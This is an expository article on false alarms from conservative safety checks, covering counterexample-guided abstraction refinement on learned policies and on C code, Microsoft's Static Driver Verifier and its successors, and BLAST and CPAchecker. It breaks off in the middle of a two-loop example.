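# False alarms from conservative safety checks on learned agents

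## How a conservative check raises a false alarm, and how refinement removes it

A conservative safety check is a program that searches a simplified model of a system, such as a device driver, a flight controller or a robot, for violations of a stated rule. The model includes everything the real system can do, plus some things it can't. So if the search finds no violation in the model, the real system has none either. If it does find one, the violation may be something the real system can't do, in which case the alarm is false. These checks were first developed for computer chips and ordinary software. Researchers have since applied them to learned agents, whose behaviour comes from training rather than being programmed by hand.

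A learned agent chooses its next action from the current state using a policy, which is usually a trained neural network. The state is the list of values that describes the situation at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. A safety property requires that some event never happen, such as a car leaving the road or an aircraft flying into the ground. Any violation occurs after a finite number of steps, and the sequence of steps that leads to it is called a counterexample.

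Most systems have too many possible behaviours to check one by one. *Model-Based Verification* (Lewis, Comella-Dorda and colleagues, 2001), a set of guidelines from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, gives the example of four processes that run side by side, each with three variables that can take five values. This system, which the guidelines call relatively simple, has 5¹² combinations, or about 250 million. A thirteenth variable would multiply the total by five, and this growth is usually called state explosion. By the early 1990s, some checkers could handle more than 10¹²⁰ states by using data structures that represent whole sets of states at once. A decade later, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2003) still called state explosion a major hurdle for large industrial designs. The problem is worse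 for agents that move through physical space, because position and speed can take infinitely many values. Testing a sample of runs can reveal violations, which are real if the test is faithful, but it cannot show that the untested runs are safe.

### Why a proof carries over and an alarm does not

Abstraction reduces the number of states by sorting the real states into groups and treating each group as a single state of a smaller model. Clarke and colleagues use existential abstraction, in which a group is a starting state if it contains at least one real starting state. The model has a step from group A to group B if at least one real state in A has a real step to a state in B.

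By the two clauses, replacing each state in a run of the real system with its group gives a run of the model. So if no run of the model enters an unsafe group, no real run enters an unsafe state. Logicians call this soundness. It requires the rule to hold for every state in a group or for none of them. A grid of cells laid over a physical space rarely lines up with the edge of the unsafe region, so a cell can contain both safe and unsafe states. In *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) take the cautious reading and treat a cell as safe only if every state in it is safe.

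The converse does not hold, because the "at least one" state can be different for each step. The model may enter group B at one state and leave it from another, chaining together real steps that no real run takes in sequence. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with an American traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If green and yellow are grouped as "go", the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself, so the model allows the light to stay at "go" forever. A check of the rule "the light always turns red again" then raises an alarm, even though the real light obeys the rule.

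In practice the model is often even looser, because working out exactly which groups connect can take too much computation. Tools approximate instead, including too many steps rather than too few. As Clarke and colleagues put it, "we trade complexity against more spurious behavior". Peper and colleagues compute where the states of a cell land after one step and draw a box around that area. Every cell the box touches counts as a successor, even if the landing area is slanted or bent and misses that cell entirely, so even a single step of the model may match no real step.

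(The vocabulary can trip a reader up. Clarke and colleagues call a false alarm a "false negative", since for them the positive result is a proof. People who think of the alarm as the positive result call the same thing a false positive.)

### The loop on a line of ten cells

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, starts from a coarse model and uses each false alarm to decide where the model needs more detail. Its standard form comes from Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*. Robert Kurshan had already used counterexamples to refine models in the early 1990s, but his method could only drop or restore whole variables. The 2000 procedure can also keep part of the information about a variable.

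An agent on a line of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, is enough to show every step. It starts on cell 0, and its policy is to move two cells to the right while its position is below 8 and otherwise to stay put. Cell 9 is unsafe. The agent's only run is 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 8 forever, so it is safe. Ten cells are few enough to trace this run by hand, but this section treats the line as too long for that.

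The loop begins with an abstraction that puts cells 0 to 4 in one group, cells 5 to 8 in another, and cell 9 by itself. The group 0–4 has a step to itself (0 leads to 2) and a step to 5–8 (4 leads to 6). The group 5–8 also has a step to itself, and it has a step to 9 because the policy would take an agent from cell 7 to cell 9.

The check itself then searches this three-group model for a path into cell 9 and finds one. Suppose the path is 0–4, 0–4, 0–4, 5–8, 9.

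The third step replays that path on the real system. Take the real starting cells in the first group, move each by one real step, keep only those that land in the next group on the path, and carry on. The surviving cells are 0, then 2, then 4, then 6. From 6 the agent moves to 8, which is not in the last group, so nothing survives. No real run follows the path, and the alarm is false. Had a cell survived to the end, replay would have turned up a real run into cell 9 and the loop would have stopped there with a genuine counterexample. (A search for the shortest path would return 0–4, 5–8, 9 instead. Replay refutes that one sooner, since 0 leads to 2 and 2 still belongs to the first group.)

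Replay also shows that the model is too coarse in the group 5–8, where the path breaks. In Clarke and colleagues' terms, cell 6 is a dead end, because the agent reaches it but cannot continue along the path. Cell 7 is a bad state, because it leads to 9 but the agent never reaches it. Cells 5 and 8 are irrelevant to this alarm. The false alarm arises because 6 and 7 are in the same group, so the refinement, the fourth step, must separate them. The loop then checks the new model and repeats until it has either a proof or a counterexample that survives replay.

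Several cuts separate 6 from 7, and the choice affects how many refinements the proof needs. The most literal cut splits off cell 7 alone. This removes the old path, but cell 5 leads to 7, so the model still has a path from the rest of the old group through 7 to 9. Splitting off 5 leaves a path because cell 3 leads to 5, and splitting off 3 leaves one because cell 1 leads to 3. No cell leads to 1, so splitting it off completes the proof. This takes four refinements in total and leaves the model with seven groups.

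The single predicate "x is even" is enough to remove the false alarm. Applied to the whole line, it gives the groups {0, 2, 4}, {1, 3}, {6, 8}, {5, 7} and {9}. An even number plus two is even, so no step of the model leads from an even group to an odd one. The agent starts on an even cell and 9 is odd, so the model has no path from the start to 9.

On a longer line, where the unsafe cell is 99 and the agent stops at 98, single cuts need 49 refinements, while the predicate still needs only one. If the line also extends left without end, single cuts never finish, because every odd cell has another odd cell two places behind it. The same problem occurs in verifiers for real programs.

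The procedure of Clarke and colleagues would not find the even numbers either. It keeps the irrelevant states together with the bad ones, so it would separate 6 from 5, 7 and 8, and it needs five refinements on this line whichever false path the search returns. They knew that such cuts are not the best available, but they proved that finding the smallest refinement that separates dead ends from bad states is NP-hard (roughly, nobody has a fast method that works in every case), so they used a quick rule that did well in their experiments. They could guarantee that the process ends on any finite model for the kinds of rule they treat, whose counterexamples are paths or loops, because each refinement splits a group and a single state cannot be split. On the ten-cell line, that allows at most seven refinements, from three groups to ten. The guarantee is less useful on a model with 10¹²⁰ states,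 where the limit can be nearly as large as the number of states.

Still, the quick rule was good enough for a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 registers, which two of the best model checkers of the day failed to verify. Clarke and colleagues' program automatically abstracted 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables, needed three refinements, and found a bug that nobody had discovered before. Fujitsu's engineers had first cut the design by hand from about 61,500 lines of code to 10,600, so people did a fair part of the abstraction.

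The loop has changed little since. Theta, a present-day verifier described in *Theta as a Horn Solver* (2025), repeats the same cycle of abstraction, check and refinement, adding new predicates where a path turns out to be spurious. Most later work has tried to improve the refinements. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026), a survey of a logical technique for deriving predicates from a failed replay, notes that a refinement may remove every false path of one length but leave those of other lengths for later rounds. For chip designs, *NeuroAbs* (2026) addresses the same slowness by first discarding every input in the counterexample that is irrelevant to the violation. If only an artificial input introduced by the abstraction remains, the violation is spurious, and the tool restores the original piece of the design at that spot. This resembles the step from "cell 7" to "odd cells",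 since both base the refinement on the reason for the alarm.

### False alarms that survive the replay

The discussion so far assumes that a coarse abstraction causes the false alarm. The two other sources are errors in the detailed model and errors in the rule. CEGAR fixes neither, because replay uses the model and the rule as people wrote them.

One cause of false alarms that refinement cannot remove is a wrong environment model. The environment model represents everything outside the system being checked, such as the operating system around a driver, the physics around a robot, or the people who press the buttons. Suppose the person who modelled the ten-cell line thought the floor was slippery, and so allowed a move to cover either one cell or two. The run 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 is then possible in the detailed model, so it passes replay and the loop reports it as genuine. If the real floor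 is dry, the alarm is false, and someone has to correct the environment model to remove it.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the floor is slippery and the model leaves that out, the check produces a proof of safety for an agent that can reach cell 9. Soundness covers only the relation between the abstraction and the detailed model. Lewis and colleagues therefore tell analysts to distrust proofs as well as alarms, and to spend the first few rounds testing the model on simple claims whose answers they already know.

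The remaining source of false alarms is a wrongly stated rule. Suppose the rule is "the agent never reaches cell 8 or beyond" when the hazard is on cell 9. The agent really does follow the run 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, which breaks the rule as written but does nothing anyone wanted to forbid. The fix is to rewrite the rule. Lewis and colleagues suggest finding such mistakes by weakening the claim and then strengthening it again. If "the system is always busy" fails, one can test "the system is busy again and again", and if that fails too, "the system can become busy at all".

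Their guidelines divide the causes of a counterexample a little differently, into an error in the claim, an error in the model and a possible defect in the system. They class an abstraction that is too coarse as an error in the model, along with errors such as missing states or invalid transitions. That is sensible enough when an analyst builds the model by hand. Distinguishing a coarse abstraction from other model errors matters more when a program does the refining, because the program can repair its own grouping but cannot establish that a floor is dry. Lewis and colleagues also warn that the causes can occur together, so an alarm may remain after the first repair.

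### Three measures with three denominators

Reports on false alarms use several percentages that are easy to mix up. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases on which the check raises an alarm. The false share of alarms is the share of all alarms that are false. The unresolved share is the share of all checks that end with neither a proof nor a confirmed violation.

Unresolved results are common enough that descriptions of these tools list them as a regular outcome. *Temporal HAL-API Dependencies as a Gateway to Formal Embedded Software Development* (2025), which applies a CEGAR checker to C programs, lists three possible outcomes: the program is correct, the program is incorrect and the checker returns a run that breaks it, or time runs out and the program may be either. The guidelines of Lewis and colleagues describe the last outcome as "nothing happens". Sometimes the limit is on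 refinements instead of time. *$S^3$* (2026), a paper on tuning grids for moving systems, uses CEGAR as a baseline, in one case on a pretrained neural-network policy, and stops it after a fixed number of refinements.

The percentages can differ widely. Suppose 960 of 1,000 policies are safe and 40 are unsafe. The check proves 840 of the safe policies safe, raises alarms on 96 and leaves 24 unresolved. It raises alarms on 32 of the unsafe policies and leaves 8 unresolved, and it proves none of them safe because it is sound.

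| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 96 false alarms | 960 safe policies | 10% |
| False share of alarms | 96 false alarms | 128 alarms | 75% |
| Unresolved share | 32 unresolved results | 1,000 checks | 3.2% |

With the same check, a developer with a safe policy has a 10% chance of an alarm, while a reviewer finds that three out of four alarms are false. The false share depends heavily on how many of the policies are unsafe. If half of a batch of 1,000 policies are unsafe, and the check still flags 10% of safe policies and 80% of unsafe ones, it raises 50 false alarms and 400 true ones. The false share drops to 11%, even though the check hasn't improved.

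The unresolved share belongs next to the other two because a tool can move cases from one category to another. CEGAR reports only the paths that replay confirms. When the loop cannot eliminate a spurious path in time, the case is counted as unresolved, so a CEGAR tool can show very few false alarms and still fail to prove most of the properties that hold.

### Refinement on a trained policy

Peper and colleagues made one of the few direct measurements of what the loop does for a learned policy. They trained a small neural network to drive the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car must reach the top of a steep slope by pushing left, pushing right or doing nothing. The rule they checked is that the car eventually reaches the top. This isn't strictly a safety property, since only an endless run can break it, but the abstraction works the same way. They divided the car's positions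 and speeds into a grid of 20 by 20 cells and identified the cells from which the check could prove success. For comparison, they used a much denser analysis to find the cells from which the policy does succeed.

Before refinement, the check proved success for 8% of the cells where it should have, and afterwards it did so for 43%. If every cell without a proof counts as an alarm, including unresolved cells, the false-alarm rate fell from 92% to 57%. The model grew from 400 cells to about 6,500, and the build took 77 minutes.

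That is a large improvement, but it looks less impressive next to another result from the same tutorial. A plain grid of 100 by 100 cells with no refinement proved 84% and took under a second to build. For a two-dimensional system, it seems one may as well start with small cells. The number of small cells multiplies with each added dimension, so the refinement loop was supposed to help in higher dimensions. It did not help on a three-dimensional unicycle that steers around an obstacle under a hand-written controller. The share of provable cells stayed at 9% with the tighter way of computing steps and fell from 9% to under 5% with boxes.

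Peper and colleagues attribute this to cells that have a step back to themselves, the same defect as in the traffic light. In the model, the unicycle can stay in one cell forever, though the real one moves at constant speed. Splitting the cell tends to produce smaller cells with the same defect. It worked better to prove separately that every real run leaves the cell within a set number of steps, and then delete the step from the cell to itself. On a finer grid, with the tighter method, this doubled the share of provable cells from 20% to 40%. When they built the model from sampled steps, the share rose from 24% to 63%, but sampling can miss a rare real step, so this result isn't fully guaranteed.

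## Static Driver Verifier: from research prototype to release requirement

A device driver is the program that connects an operating system to a piece of hardware, such as a keyboard or a disk. Most Windows drivers run inside the kernel, the core of the system, where one bad driver can crash the whole machine. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) attributes 85% of Windows XP crashes to driver bugs. Many of these bugs are hard to trigger in testing. Code reviews and extensive testing missed one in the Windows parallel port driver because it occurs only if the port is removed while the system is closing it, for instance when someone pulls a laptop out of its docking station.

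Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani of Microsoft Research began the SLAM project in early 2000 to find such bugs by analysing source code. SLAM runs the CEGAR loop on ordinary C programs. *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004) describes how the prototype grew into a product, Static Driver Verifier (SDV). The Windows side of the company wrote down the requirements SDV had to meet before wide use, including that no more than one in four reports be a false alarm. By 2009 Microsoft required its own drivers to pass SDV before shipping with Windows 7.

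### From C code to yes-or-no variables

SDV checks whether a driver follows the rules for calling Windows. A typical rule is that a driver must strictly alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock. SDV turns the rule into a small state machine with the states "locked" and "unlocked" and inserts calls to it into the driver's code. Acquiring the lock twice in a row leads to an error statement, so SDV only has to check whether any run can reach that statement.

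SLAM abstracts a C program into a Boolean program with the same branches, loops and procedure calls. The Boolean program has only yes-or-no variables, each recording whether a predicate such as "the lock is held" is true. In 2006 Ball and colleagues gave the example of a driver with 100,000 lines. If the lock rule needs only one predicate, the Boolean program has about 200,000 states, two for each line, which a model checker can search easily. Where the C program branches on a condition that no predicate covers, the Boolean program may take either branch.

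The SLAM2 paper, discussed below, contains a program short enough to follow by hand. In ordinary C notation it is:

```
x = y;
x = x + 1;
if (a > 0)
    a = a + 1;
if (x == y + 2)
    ERROR;
```

Suppose the first Boolean program tracks no predicates. Both tests can then go either way, and the search finds a path to ERROR that skips the line `a = a + 1`. Replay works backwards along this path. x must equal y + 2 at the last test, and a must be zero or less at the test before it. The two assignments at the top set x to y + 1, which turns the condition on x into y + 1 = y + 2. No value of y satisfies that, so the alarm is false.

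A theorem prover identifies the conditions that contradict each other, which do not include the condition on the variable a. The engine derives its new predicate, "x equals y + 2", from those conditions alone. The next Boolean program has one variable for this predicate. The assignments set that variable to false and the last test checks it, so no path reaches ERROR, whatever the value of a.

Real drivers need a few more rounds. On 26 sample drivers, the 2006 version went through the loop 5.6 times on average, with a median of two, and tracked about eight predicates at each point in the program.

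A driver is an incomplete program that both calls Windows and is called by it. SDV therefore surrounds the driver with a handwritten environment model. In this model, a main procedure calls the driver as Windows would, and simplified versions of the kernel functions handle the driver's calls. If a real kernel function can fail, its simplified version may return either success or failure, and SLAM checks the driver against both.

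This model, together with the rules, produced most of the early false alarms. Ball and colleagues ran SDV on 126 drivers, investigated 65 of the 206 reported defects with the drivers' developers, and found that 53 were real and 12 were false alarms. The false alarms came mainly from an oversimplified kernel function, a wrong rule, or a main procedure that called the driver in an order Windows never uses. Checkers for Linux drivers have the same problem. Replay cannot detect any of these mistakes, so people had to find them. The rules for power management and for plugging in devices took especially long to settle, because kernel experts sometimes disagreed about what the rule was. The team would write a rule, show the experts the violations it produced, and rewrite it, which took "a tremendous amount of time and energy".

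### Where the loop gets stuck

*SLAM2* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2010) gives three reasons why CEGAR can still report false alarms in practice and describes a rebuilt engine meant to report fewer.

One reason is that the underlying problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can work out, for every C program, whether a run can reach a given statement. The replay may therefore end with "don't know". The 2006 version of SDV showed users such paths the same way as confirmed ones.

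Computing the most exact Boolean program for a set of predicates is slow, so SLAM computes a looser one. The same false path can then reappear even though the predicates that refute it are already in the program. Replaying the path produces no new predicates, so the loop makes no progress. Early versions stopped at this point with the message "no difference found". This happened often enough to delay a release until the team improved the handling of pointers (variables that hold the address of other data).

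Finally, the loop may never end, as with the endless line of cells. The makers of later verifiers such as BLAST put much work into choosing predicates that avoid this. SDV instead limits time and memory. When a run hits the limit, the last path the engine examined was false, since a real path would have ended the loop. For this reason, Ball and colleagues count a run that ends without an answer as a false alarm, although the user never sees a defect report. They call such runs "not-useful results", but the term used here is "unresolved results".

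SLAM2 reduces the loss of precision by abstracting a whole block of statements at once. In the short program, the old engine would translate `x = y` and `x = x + 1` separately. After the first assignment, "x equals y + 2" is false. Whether it is still false after the second depends on whether x was equal to y + 1 before it, and the Boolean program has no variable for that. The predicate becomes "maybe", the false path returns, and the loop needs another round to add "x equals y + 1". SLAM2 translates the two lines together. Because they leave x equal to y + 1, it can tell that "x equals y + 2" is false without a second predicate.

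The old engine replayed paths only forwards, stopping at the first point where the path became impossible. SLAM2 replays them in both directions, so it can also start from the error and find a contradiction near the end. The forward pass records which variable each pointer refers to on that path. Without this record, if the program wrote through a pointer that could refer to any of ten variables, the backward pass would have to consider all ten.

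A single false path can contain several contradictions. If the first gives no new predicate, SLAM2 sets aside that contradiction's conditions and looks for another contradiction, whereas the old engine would soon have given up. The extra predicates make the Boolean program slower to search, and Ball and colleagues would have liked a way to drop those that turned out to be useless.

### What the fall to "under 4%" counts

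The SLAM2 paper's subtitle gives a false alarm rate of under 4%, and its abstract gives the earlier rate as 25.7%. Both figures are for drivers written for the Windows Driver Model (WDM), an older and more intricate interface. The test suite had 69 of these drivers, and each check tested one driver against one rule. Ball and colleagues tested the old release, the new release with the old engine, and the new release with SLAM2. The last row of the table is recalculated from their counts and does not appear in their paper.

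| | Old release, old engine | New release, old engine | New release, SLAM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 68 | 83 | 83 |
| Checks | 4,692 | 5,727 | 5,727 |
| Defects reported | 157 | 564 | 512 |
| False defects, as a share of reports | 31 (19.7%) | 51 (9.0%) | 2 (0.4%) |
| Unresolved results, as a share of checks | 285 (6%) | 123 (2.1%) | 187 (3.3%) |
| *Recalculated:* both together, as a share of checks | 316 (6.7%) | 174 (3.0%) | 189 (3.3%) |

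The 25.7% is 19.7% plus 6%, and the "under 4%" is 0.4% plus 3.3%. Each sum adds a share of the reports to a share of the checks, so neither is a percentage of any single total. As a share of all checks, the fall is from 6.7% to 3.3%, which is still a halving but much smaller than a fall from 25.7% to under 4%.

In the middle column, the old engine with the new rules and environment model already has a combined figure of 3.0%, slightly better than SLAM2's. The new engine still helped. Ball and colleagues credit most of the drop in unresolved results to the better rules and environment model, but they found some of the bugs in these by running SLAM2. Only 2 of SLAM2's 512 defect reports were false, compared with 51 of 564 before, which is far better for someone reading the reports. SLAM2 achieved this largely by giving no answer in cases where the old engine had given a wrong one.

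A check-by-check comparison of the two engines lists 52 false defects that disappeared with SLAM2, one more than the table above counts in total. SLAM2 ran out of time or memory in 36 of these cases, stopped in 11 because it found no new predicates, and passed the driver in only 5. The old engine had given a definite answer, right or wrong, on 112 of the 187 checks that SLAM2 left unresolved. SLAM2 settled 48 checks that the old engine had not.

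Reporting a case as "unresolved" instead of as a "false defect" saves the developer from studying an error path that cannot happen, but it still doesn't provide a proof. The overall unresolved rate also understates how often the loop failed, because 2,477 of the 5,727 checks never entered it. A quick analysis of which procedures call which had already shown that the error statement was unreachable in those checks. SLAM2 failed to resolve 5.8% of the remaining 3,250.

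The 0.4% also needs care because the test suite mixed shipped drivers and samples with test drivers in which Microsoft had planted defects. Planted defects add true reports and so lower the false share. In *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, Ball, Levin and Rajamani (2011) give a worse figure for the same release, saying that about 90% of the defects it reported on WDM drivers were real. They do not say which drivers this covers, so the mix of drivers may or may not explain the gap.

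Results for a newer interface, the Kernel-Mode Driver Framework, show more clearly how much the engine contributed. In the old release, 75 of the 300 defects reported on these drivers were false. In the new release, none of 271 were, and the old engine did exactly as well as SLAM2. Ball and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the rules and the environment model. The interface was also easier to check. Its designers were still working on it when the SDV team wrote the first rules, and they tried to change it when a rule was awkward to express.

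### Passes that were not proofs

SLAM2 ran out of time or memory on a further 64 checks that the old engine had passed. Ball and colleagues mark these cases as neutral rather than counting them against SLAM2, because they had strong evidence that the old passes were not sound.

The suspected part of the old engine ran when the loop got stuck. It removed steps from the Boolean program that the C program could not take, instead of adding predicates. In some cases it removed too much, so the Boolean program no longer contained everything the driver could do. Finding no path to the error then didn't prove that the driver could not reach it. Ball and colleagues call this "false verification" and describe it as a real but little acknowledged problem with verification tools.

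Ball and colleagues found the old engine's false passes only because they had a second engine, SLAM2, to compare it with. False passes are harder to notice than false defects because they give developers no error path to examine and dispute. Even after the comparison, the team considered it unrealistic to investigate all 64 cases, so it is unknown how many of those drivers broke a rule. SLAM2 may also have missed defects, since it passed two drivers on which the old engine had reported what the testers classed as true defects. Avoiding false passes also seems to have made checking slower. On checks that both engines passed, SLAM2 took 65% longer, which the team attributed to the old engine's excessive pruning.

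YOGI, another Microsoft engine, combines proof with testing. In a run of both YOGI and SLAM2 on the WDM drivers, 18 of YOGI's 523 reported defects were false, compared with 2 of SLAM2's 520. YOGI missed 18 true defects that SLAM2 found, and SLAM2 missed 2 that YOGI found.

SDV was useful despite this. Microsoft ran it late in the development of Windows 7, after all its other tools, and it still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. Microsoft fixed all of the bugs.

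### Corral and the limited search

In the Windows 8.1 release, Microsoft replaced SLAM with an engine called Corral, which searches every run of the driver up to a set number of passes through each loop (Lal and Qadeer, 2014, *Powering the Static Driver Verifier using Corral*). If Corral has found neither a proof nor a defect by then, it stops and reports "no bugs found", which is a weaker claim than a pass from SLAM was meant to be.

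The limit matters because drivers often contain long loops. Many drivers fill a 28-entry table in a loop when they start, and a search that allows only three passes through the loop never reaches the code after it. With such a limit on every loop, Corral missed 109 defects in the test suite. Lal and Qadeer therefore had the engine estimate how many passes each loop needs before it can end, and replaced the rest of very long loops with an approximation. This reduced the missed defects to 23.

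SLAM missed 181 real defects on the same suite of 5,166 checks, which covered 59 of the hardest drivers the SDV team had encountered. It also left 430 checks unresolved, compared with 209 for Corral, and reported 10 false defects, compared with 7. SLAM therefore found fewer of the real defects than Corral, even though SLAM was designed to cover every behaviour and Corral stopped early.

SLAM missed 65 of the 158 additional defects that Corral found because it timed out. It missed another 88 because it assumed that, of the many pointers a driver receives from Windows, no two refer to the same object. Corral did not make this assumption.

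Lal and Qadeer illustrate both sides of this change. In one driver, a routine deletes whatever object a certain field points to. SDV's model of Windows never fills in that field, but in reality it always points to the object that Windows has just passed to the routine. The routine therefore deletes an object it should keep, and SLAM missed the bug. In another driver, a routine completes two requests from two fields. If both fields held the same request, the driver would break the rule against completing a request twice. The SDV team's experts knew that the two requests are always different, so Corral's report was false. The two cases look alike in the code, and only knowledge of Windows tells them apart. All 7 of Corral's false defects were like the second case, a small number compared with the 88 real defects it found.

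Lal and Qadeer also switched off parts of the engine to measure each part's effect. Drivers commonly store several on-off flags as the individual bits of one number. When Corral treated operations on bits as unknown functions, the number of false defects rose from 7 to at least 67. An equally crude treatment of memory produced at least 65. The additional false defects came from simplifying the C language, not from Windows or the rules.

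### Giving the environment the benefit of the doubt

SDV still depended on a detailed model of Windows for each class of driver, which took weeks to months to build. Without one, a check had to allow for any behavior by the environment, and false alarms dominated the results. The existing models were also too loose for some new rules. Many of their simplified kernel functions could return a null pointer at any time, which caused no problems until the team began checking for the use of null pointers.

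*Angelic Checking within Static Driver Verifier* (Lahiri, Lal and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that checks the violations Corral finds. For each one, the tool looks for a reasonable assumption about the environment that would rule it out. If it finds one that is consistent with the assumptions it has already made, it suppresses the alarm.

In one example, a procedure takes two pointers, x and y, frees the memory behind x and then writes to the memory behind y. The write is an error if x and y point to the same place, but the tool assumes that they do not and reports nothing. A second procedure calls the first and then frees x again if a flag f is set. The only assumption about the inputs that avoids this double free is that f is never set. That would mean the programmer had written a line that can never run, so the tool rejects the assumption and reports a defect.

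The filter removed tens of thousands of false paths across nearly a thousand drivers, and the new checks led to 112 confirmed bugs. For the rule against using null pointers, 58 of 61 reports on 192 drivers were true. For a rule about interrupt priorities, 26 of 29 were true, and two of the three false reports arose because the tool had assumed a priority of −1. Real priorities run from 0 to 31, and adding that range to the model removed both false alarms. Removing two of the false null-pointer reports would have required better models of particular kernel functions, which Lahiri and colleagues judged not worth building.

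Several of the researchers spent a few months of 2016 judging just the 61 null-pointer reports, which they inspected and discussed with driver experts. An early version of a rule against using freed memory did much worse, with 69 reports and 7 new bugs. Most of its false alarms came from two deliberately broad choices, one of which was to treat any outside function with "free" in its name as one that frees memory.

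Angelic checking gives up the guarantee of a conservative check, because a wrong assumption can suppress an alarm about a real bug. Lahiri and colleagues openly accept this. They aim to find more bugs and do not claim to show that none remain. They say they would not accept more false alarms in exchange, because customers would push back if spurious reports slowed their work. By then, false alarms also affected companies outside Microsoft, because a driver needed an SDV run to be certified for Windows Server.

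### CodeQL and the end of support

Microsoft has since retired SDV. The last development kit to include it dates from October 2023, and the kit for Windows 24H2 leaves it out. SDV's successor is CodeQL, a tool maintained at GitHub that stores a program's code as a database and lets developers query it for suspicious patterns. Microsoft's *SDV Deprecation Announcement* says the company chose CodeQL because it works on a wider range of driver projects, a dedicated team looks after its engine, and developers can write and improve the queries themselves. It also calls the switch the right way to balance Microsoft's resources. The announcement does not name false alarms as a reason, though it asks developers which SDV rules had given them trouble with false positives. It concedes that CodeQL cannot yet match SDV's queries or user experience.

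Few of the driver developers who responded to Microsoft's announcement on an industry forum were sorry that it was dropping SDV. One wrote that "running SDV has become very problematic", and another that it had been finding less and less of use. A third complained that Microsoft's older analysis tools now missed serious errors they used to catch. None of them mentioned too many false alarms, though only a handful of developers commented.

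Certification now depends on CodeQL, and *Announcing Updated Static Analysis Requirement for Windows Driver Certification* (Eze, 2025) extended the requirement to software drivers such as those used by antivirus and anti-cheat programs. The current rules deal with false alarms by dividing the queries into two sets. According to Microsoft's *Run CodeQL Analysis on Windows Driver Code*, a driver fails certification if any query in the "must-fix" set reports a defect, even if the developer has marked the report as suppressed. The wider "must-run" set includes queries that may produce false positives. Developers must run these queries and submit the results, which Microsoft tells them to review, but a report from a query outside the must-fix set does not block the driver.

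## BLAST and CPAchecker: choosing a refinement, and loops that never finish

When a check ran too long, Static Driver Verifier stopped it without giving an answer. Two university checkers, BLAST from Berkeley and CPAchecker from LMU Munich, run CEGAR on C programs. They put more work into choosing predicates, so that the loop needs fewer rounds and is more likely to end, but on some safe programs it still never does.

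### Refining only where the false path runs

Earlier CEGAR tools built a new abstract model from scratch after each false alarm. Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues (2002), in *Lazy Abstraction*, introduced BLAST, which keeps its model and adds detail only where a false path needs it. A simplified version of their main example is:

```
do {
    lock();
    seen = n;
    if (?) { unlock(); n = n + 1; }
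} while (n != seen);
unlock();
```

The question mark stands for a condition that the checker ignores, so either branch is possible. As before, the program must strictly alternate between taking and releasing the lock. It obeys this rule because n changes exactly when the program releases the lock, and the loop then runs again and takes the lock back.

BLAST can start by tracking only whether the program holds the lock. Its search finds a path that takes the lock, releases it inside the `if`, leaves the loop and releases it again. BLAST then works backwards from the error, using a theorem prover to check at each step whether the states the search reached there could lead to the error. The prover first rules this out at the top of the loop, because from there the path sets `seen` equal to `n`, adds one to `n` and then leaves the loop, which requires the two to be equal. The prover's refutation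 contains the predicate "`n` equals `seen`".

BLAST adds this predicate from the top of the loop onwards and resumes the search there, keeping the results of what it has already explored elsewhere. The full example has another branch before this loop, where a different false alarm requires a different predicate, so the finished proof tracks different predicates in different parts of the program.

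This saves work because the computation needed for an abstraction can grow exponentially with the number of predicates. For a simplified 370-line serial driver, BLAST needed 28 predicates but never tracked more than 18 at any one place. For a 6,473-line floppy-disk driver, it needed only five predicates and took about two seconds.

One Linux driver produced a false alarm that no predicate could remove. The path ran through a macro called BUG, which crashes the system. BLAST did not model the crash, so it continued past the macro and found a second release of the lock. Henzinger and colleagues changed the rule to apply only when no crash occurs, and BLAST then proved that the driver obeys it.

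### Separating the start of a path from its end

BLAST originally took its predicates from the prover's refutation. It later became the first software verifier to compute its abstractions with Craig interpolation, according to *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking Revisited* (2022). This method splits an impossible path in two and looks for a statement, called an interpolant, that the first part guarantees and the second part contradicts. The interpolant may mention only variables that both parts use. The logician William Craig proved in 1957 that such a statement always exists in first-order logic.

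Suppose a path sets t to 5, copies t into x and y, and then passes a test that x and y differ. If the path is cut just before the test, an interpolant cannot contain t, because t does not appear in the test. Both "x equals y" and "x is 5 and y is 5" meet all the conditions. Cutting the path at every step gives an interpolant for each point along it, so the checker can determine both what to track and where, which suits lazy abstraction well.

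"x equals y" is usually the more useful of the two, because it would still hold if the program copied a number other than 5. But both satisfy the definition, so a prover may return either.

A path can also be impossible for several unrelated reasons. Suppose a path sets a flag and a counter to 0, goes once round a loop that adds 1 to the counter, and then passes the tests "the flag is 1" and "the counter is 1,000". Either test alone makes the path impossible. Refining on the flag adds the predicate "the flag is 0", which refutes the path however often the loop runs. Refining on the counter instead adds "the counter is 1", and the next false path goes round the loop twice.

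An interpolation engine normally returns only one explanation of why a path is impossible. Beyer, Löwe and Wendler (2015), in *Domain-Type-Guided Refinement Selection Based on Sliced Path Prefixes*, make several weakened copies of the path, removing some conditions from each but keeping it impossible, and compute interpolants for each copy. CPAchecker can then choose among the sets of interpolants, for example selecting one about flags rather than loop counters. They also proved that an interpolant for a weakened copy is an interpolant for the original path, so any of the sets rules out the original false alarm.

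This makes each refinement slower, but Beyer and colleagues accept the extra time because a better model shortens the rest of the search. SLAM2 also looked for a second contradiction, but only when the first produced no new predicate.

### Two loops that never finish

Having a choice of reasons doesn't help if every reason involves a counter. The standard example is a program of four lines:

```
x = 0;  y = 0;
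while (?)      { x = x + 1;  y = y + 1; }
while (x != 0) { x = x - 1;  y = y - 1; }
if (y != 0) ERROR;
```

The first loop can run any number of times. Since x and y rise and fall together, y is also 0 when the second loop brings x down to 0, so the program never reaches the error.

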